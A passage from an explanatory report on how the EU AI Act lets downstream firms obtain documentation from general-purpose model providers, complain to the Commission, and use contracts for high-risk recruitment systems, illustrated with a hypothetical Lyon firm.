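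A provider that has not signed the Code still has the full duty under Article 53(1)(b). Under Article 53(4), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, unless it complies with a European harmonised standard. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so this applies to it for transparency. Such a provider has not committed to a contact point or a 14-day limit, but it needs a reliable way to get the documentation to customers and answer their questions. A customer can ask for a deadline in the contract.

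### Complaining about a refusal

Before complaining, the Lyon firm should ask the provider which answer is secret and why, and offer to accept a range or sign a confidentiality agreement. If the provider still refuses, the firm can use the exchange as evidence. The firm should also check that the provider owes the documentation, because it would have no basis for a complaint if the model is open-source and exempt, or is an older model with a deadline in August 2027.

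Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to lodge a complaint alleging an infringement of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*, the complaint must give reasons and contain at least:

- the model provider's point of contact;
- the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reason why the downstream provider believes that the model provider infringed them; and
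- any other information that the complainant considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

The relevant provision for the Lyon firm is Article 53(1)(b), and its complaint should state whether the provider omitted an item in Annex XII or failed to give the firm a good understanding of the model. A complaint that only says "the documentation is inadequate" would give the AI Office little to work with. The firm would do better to attach its question about French CVs and the provider's refusal, and explain which obligation it cannot meet without an answer.

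The European Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026. Under its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), complainants fill in and sign a form, explain why they qualify as downstream providers and send it by email. They can write in any official EU language, and the Commission encourages them to attach supporting documents. The Commission gives each complaint a reference number and tells the complainant if the matter is outside its remit. Article 89 sets no deadline for a decision.

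The channel is confidential, but complainants must identify themselves, and the company they complain about may find out who they are. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, reports from the channel's privacy statement that the parties concerned can obtain access to the file to defend themselves. The risk of being identified may deter a small company that depends on the supplier. The Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file. It also has an anonymous whistleblower tool, but only people with a professional connection to providers or deployers, such as an engineer at the model company, are eligible to use it.

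### Companies that have not yet integrated the model

A company that only intends to integrate a model has a right to the documentation but may have no right to complain if it does not receive it. Article 89(2) lets "downstream providers" complain, and the Act defines these as providers of systems that integrate a model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* similarly describes the channel as open to providers of a system "containing an integrated GPAI model from another provider" (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

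This leaves a gap, because a company may have decided against integrating a model because the provider refused the documentation. The Code's definition of downstream providers also includes those who intend to integrate a model, but a voluntary code cannot extend a right in the Act. Such a company cannot use the Commission's general complaints tool for this either, because the tool excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55.

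Some of these companies may still qualify. Suppose the Lyon firm already sells a product built on one model and wants to switch to another, whose developer refuses to provide documentation. The firm is a downstream provider because of its existing product, and Article 89(2) does not expressly require the complaint to concern the model inside that product. A start-up without any product could not use this argument. It could still write to the AI Office informally, since the office can investigate on its own initiative under *Recital 162*, but it could not require the office to treat its letter as a complaint.

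### What the Commission can do

The Commission can request information from model providers, and Article 101(1) allows it to fine them (EdLaw, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

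The limit is the higher of the two amounts, which are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A model provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, and one with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €300 million. A fine would not in itself give the Lyon firm the missing information, so the firm may also want to rely on its contract, including any written agreement under Article 25(4).

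Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers that the office expects them to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

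These requests came from the AI Office, and Mätzler does not link them to any customer's complaint. The Commission's pages on its complaint channels and PPC Land's report on those channels mention no complaint or decision about Article 53(1)(b). The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so some may be pending without public knowledge.

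## Using the information to build a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the whole system complies with Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, including the parts made by other companies. Recruitment software is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Lyon firm must therefore produce evidence about a model that it did not build and, if the model is closed, cannot inspect.

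### The recruitment case study

Punzi and colleagues worked through this situation with Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. In their scenario, software extracts the facts from CVs and job descriptions, converts them into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. At several of these stages, the software uses another company's language model without further training.

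The researchers and the bank's development and compliance teams first agreed on terms and the scenario. They then split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for a high-risk system, into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 accompanying questions. The questions cover, for example, which languages the tool supports and whether errors in an outside system could cause faults. Finally, they examined which answers depend on the model provider.

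Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the toolkit with users, and job applicants did not help design it. It is a good guide to what a careful company would ask, but there is no evidence yet that answering all 488 questions would satisfy an authority.

### Matching the evidence to the duties

The table below sorts the evidence for four duties by where the Lyon firm can get it. It draws on the examples in the case study and on Schnurr's list of what suppliers might share, from *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE. Schnurr's list does not cover human oversight.

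| Duty | Annex XII supplies | The firm can produce | Only the model provider has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended tasks, suitable systems, prohibited uses | Comparison of scores for different groups of applicants | Risks it found, its countermeasures, the scope of its tests |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Type, origin and curation of the data | Records on its own test CVs | Data quality checks, known gaps, results of bias checks on the data |
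| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Software versions, maximum input and output | Error rates on real CVs, resistance to manipulated ones | Results of its own tests, unpublished vulnerabilities, planned updates |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Almost nothing beyond the intended use | Tests of how a changed CV changes the score, a way for recruiters to overrule it | Access to the model's internal workings |

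For risk management, the firm can learn a lot by testing. Suppose it takes 1,000 CVs and makes two versions of each that differ only in the first name. If the tool shortlists 300 of the versions with a man's name and 255 of those with a woman's, the firm has found a gap of 4.5 percentage points. It can remove the names and run the test again. But the test cannot show whether the model provider knew of the problem or had tried to correct it, and Annex XII has no item for either.

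Testing also costs money, and Engler and Renda (2022) warned in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that companies that pay for a model by volume have a reason to test it less. At 2,000 tokens per application, the test above uses four million tokens. Running the test once is manageable, but the firm would have to repeat it for every language, every protected characteristic and every new version of the model.

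How much the firm needs to know about training data depends on how one reads Article 10. If a company develops a system without training a model, most of the article's requirements apply only to its testing data. The case study's published questions on design choices and data sources follow this approach. Paul and Nandy (2026) likewise argue in *Governance-as-Code* that a company must document only the data it controls, such as the documents its system looks up. On this view, the vague data entries in Annex XII matter less than they seem to, because the firm could meet most of Article 10's requirements with a good set of test CVs.

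Schnurr thinks suppliers should provide more information, including separate details of the training, validation and testing data where relevant. Under Article 9, the firm has a reason to ask for this even on the narrower reading of Article 10, because a lack of French CVs in the training data is a foreseeable source of error.

The firm can measure accuracy on the finished product, but the result no longer holds once the provider updates a hosted model. The firm's own changes can also affect accuracy. Paul and Nandy describe a credit-advice chatbot whose error rate rises from 4% to 9% after its operator rebuilds the document index, even though the model is unchanged. They propose a set of automated checks, which found everything a manual audit had found on two company systems, with about 75% less labour. Neither system was a recruitment tool. The check on the model's original training data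 only confirms that the provider's public summary exists in machine-readable form, so it would not show whether the data suited French CVs.

A longer information sheet would help only a little with human oversight. Recruiters have to understand a score well enough to reject it, and under Article 86 the employer may have to explain a decision to the applicant. The firm can find out which facts affect the score by changing one line of a CV at a time, but it would need access to the model itself to examine how the model produces the score.

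A national authority that inspects the tool may know more about the model than the firm does. Under the Code's Transparency Chapter (European Commission, 2025), national authorities can obtain model information through the AI Office, in particular to assess high-risk systems built on another company's model.

### What an open model changes

With downloadable weights, the firm can stay on one version, examine the model's internal calculations and keep its own logs. Punzi and colleagues mark the additional evidence that open models make possible, such as analyses of which features of a CV influenced a score. Some of the items they mark, including results on public benchmarks, are also available to customers who use a closed model through an API, so the advantage of open models lies in the analyses that require the weights.

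A firm that builds on an open-weight model can investigate the model itself, but the weights do not reveal the training data, and a model with billions of parameters is hard to interpret even when all of them are public. If the open-source exemption applies, the firm also has no right to the Annex XII documentation.

Engler and Renda thought this trade-off was worthwhile. They recommended that the Act discourage API access for high-risk uses, either by requiring model providers to collaborate with their customers or by encouraging providers to give customers the model itself with extensive documentation. The final Act does not favour either form of access.

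### The written agreement

A contract can cover what Annex XII leaves out. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. What they specify must be based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

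The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists an "AI model" among the things a supplier may provide. The original wording, which myctrl.tools reproduces, listed only systems, tools, services, components and processes. The change makes clear that model providers fall under the rule.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. The author of an open-source program for reading PDF files does not need an agreement with the Lyon firm, but the provider of an open model needs one, even if it is exempt from Annex XII. In practice, the provider may not know that the firm has downloaded the model.

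Schnurr proposes that the duty should arise only if the supplier has a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Other information would pass along the chain of existing contracts, for instance from the model provider to a cloud company and then to the Lyon firm. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such uses. Without these limits, Schnurr argues, rules for high-risk systems would spread to the whole market for digital services, and some suppliers might withdraw.

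This is workable, but Article 25(4) contains no such limit, and adding one would remove most of the rule for open models. CERRE's project also received support from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which supply such components, although the paper gives only Schnurr's own views.

For a closed model, the Lyon firm should ask for at least the following:

- the provider's test results on French text and on bias, with the known causes of failure;
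- notice before the model changes, and time to test the new version while the old one still runs;
- relevant logs that the provider keeps of the tool's requests;
- prompt warning of serious incidents and security flaws, including those that other customers discover.

The last point matters because, as CERRE pointed out in 2025, the Act does not require providers of models without systemic risk to tell downstream companies about serious incidents. The request for logs relates to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

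In Schnurr's reading, the firm may request only information it needs to meet a specific obligation, and it may ask more about components that have more effect on the system's risks. A model that scores applicants affects almost all of those risks, so on this reading the firm may ask a lot about it.

Article 25 also has a gap in its protection of trade secrets, because paragraph 5 applies to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, since paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. Recital 88 does protect suppliers' secrets, and the parties can agree on confidentiality in any case.

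The amended Article 25(2) is a useful template for the contract. It applies when a company turns someone else's finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. The Lyon firm cannot rely on this rule because it integrates a model rather than a finished system, but it can ask for the same disclosures and access in its contract.

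### Model terms and guidelines still to come

The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had not done so by November 2026, according to Punzi and colleagues. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) calls for clauses similar to the standard ones companies use under data protection law. These clauses would require model providers to supply the Annex XII information, report newly discovered risks and help fix them.

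Guidelines on the value chain are also still pending. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed them among its projects for 2026. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates that statement to 4 December 2025. The Commission released draft guidelines on another item from the list, the classification of high-risk systems, on 19 May 2026, after delays reported in Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. No draft on the value chain appears to have followed by early December.

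Companies can borrow from other templates in the meantime. SCL (2024), a British society for technology lawyers, offers sample clauses for allocating responsibilities under the Act, but describes them as illustrative. A network of public buyers has published clauses for buying AI systems, and Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that some may also suit private companies. The Lyon firm would have to adapt these clauses to cover the supply of a model rather than a system.

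### How lawmakers divided the work

The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose models. Engler and Renda explain that developers of these models would almost always have escaped its requirements, because a system could be high-risk only if it had an intended purpose. In May 2022, the French presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed that developers of general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products should themselves meet requirements on risk management, data governance and accuracy. Small and medium-sized companies would have been exempt, and others could have avoided the duties by expressly excluding high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

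The Council's position of December 2022 kept this idea but left the details to a later Commission act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties for "foundation models", including documentation that would help downstream companies comply. It also wanted to make unfair contract terms non-binding when a supplier imposed them on a small company or start-up.

In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models instead of binding rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, feared that sparing large developers from such rules would push the costs onto the small firms that build on their models.

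In December 2023, the negotiators reached a compromise that gave model providers their own duties but left the requirements for high-risk systems with the provider of the finished system. The Act does not include Parliament's rule on unfair contract terms, so a small firm that accepts a large supplier's standard terms has to look for protection in other laws.

### Who should carry the burden

The case for placing more duties on model providers is that they have the data, computing resources and specialists, while most of their customers cannot negotiate with them. Teichmann notes that some faults, such as a model repeating personal data from its training set, are also much easier to correct at the source. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) find many unclear points and contradictions in the current rules. Punzi and colleagues cite this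 paper in arguing that the Code largely fails to remedy the lack of information downstream. They give little weight to signatories' promise to answer requests for further necessary information, although that promise is subject to trade secrecy.

The main objection is that a model provider cannot foresee every use. Engler and Renda thought that assessing each foreseeable use separately would be too burdensome, perhaps impossible. They added that an approved model would not guarantee a compliant product. The developer of the invented model could test for bias in general, but it does not know which jobs the Lyon firm's customers advertise or how their recruiters use the scores.

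The best argument for keeping the duties mainly downstream is that only the company that chooses how to use a model can assess the risk of that use. The same model is harmless in a tool that drafts birthday greetings and risky in one that rejects applicants. The Act largely follows this logic. Punzi and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2026) for the point that final responsibility for a high-risk system lies with its provider. But being responsible does not give that provider the evidence it needs to prove compliance. Even proportionate limits on disclosure may weaken that proof, a problem for which Punzi and colleagues refer to *Upstream, Downstream, and in Between* by Ebers and Vargas Penagos (2025).

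Sharing information by contract is flexible, because the parties know their product better than any legislator and can adjust the terms when it changes. Schnurr, who favours this approach, concedes that unequal power may prevent a fair agreement and that cooperation may break down during an incident, when it is most needed. Published template contract terms would help with the first problem, since a small firm could point to them as a neutral standard, but a supplier could still refuse them.

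Teichmann proposes dividing the duties according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits from the product and who can act. For Article 15, the model provider would build a robust model and disclose its known accuracy limits, the system provider would test the specific application, and the employer would monitor it in use. This is the most convincing division because it assigns each task to the company that can perform it. It also supports adding accuracy limits to the information Annex XII requires. This would create little extra work, since model providers already have to record their evaluation results for the authorities.

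### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Practice cannot yet settle this dispute, because lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the dates in the revised timetable:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment;
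- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

The original date for recruitment tools was 2 August 2026, so their providers have gained 16 months. Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems, so the written agreement will probably become mandatory only on the new dates. Until then, the Lyon firm has to negotiate without being able to rely on that obligation.

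A model provider has a weak case for withholding help until its customers' obligations apply, because Article 53(1)(b) already applies and customers must design and test their products before the deadline. The timing is tightest for tools built on older models. Providers of those models have until 2 August 2027 to supply the documentation, which leaves customers four months to use it before the deadline.

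No company has yet had to prove that a recruitment tool built on a closed model meets Articles 9 to 15, so no authority has decided whether the Annex XII information and the company's own tests are enough. That may not change in December 2027, because providers of recruitment tools assess their own conformity, without an outside body. The first official judgement may not come until an authority inspects a product already on the market.
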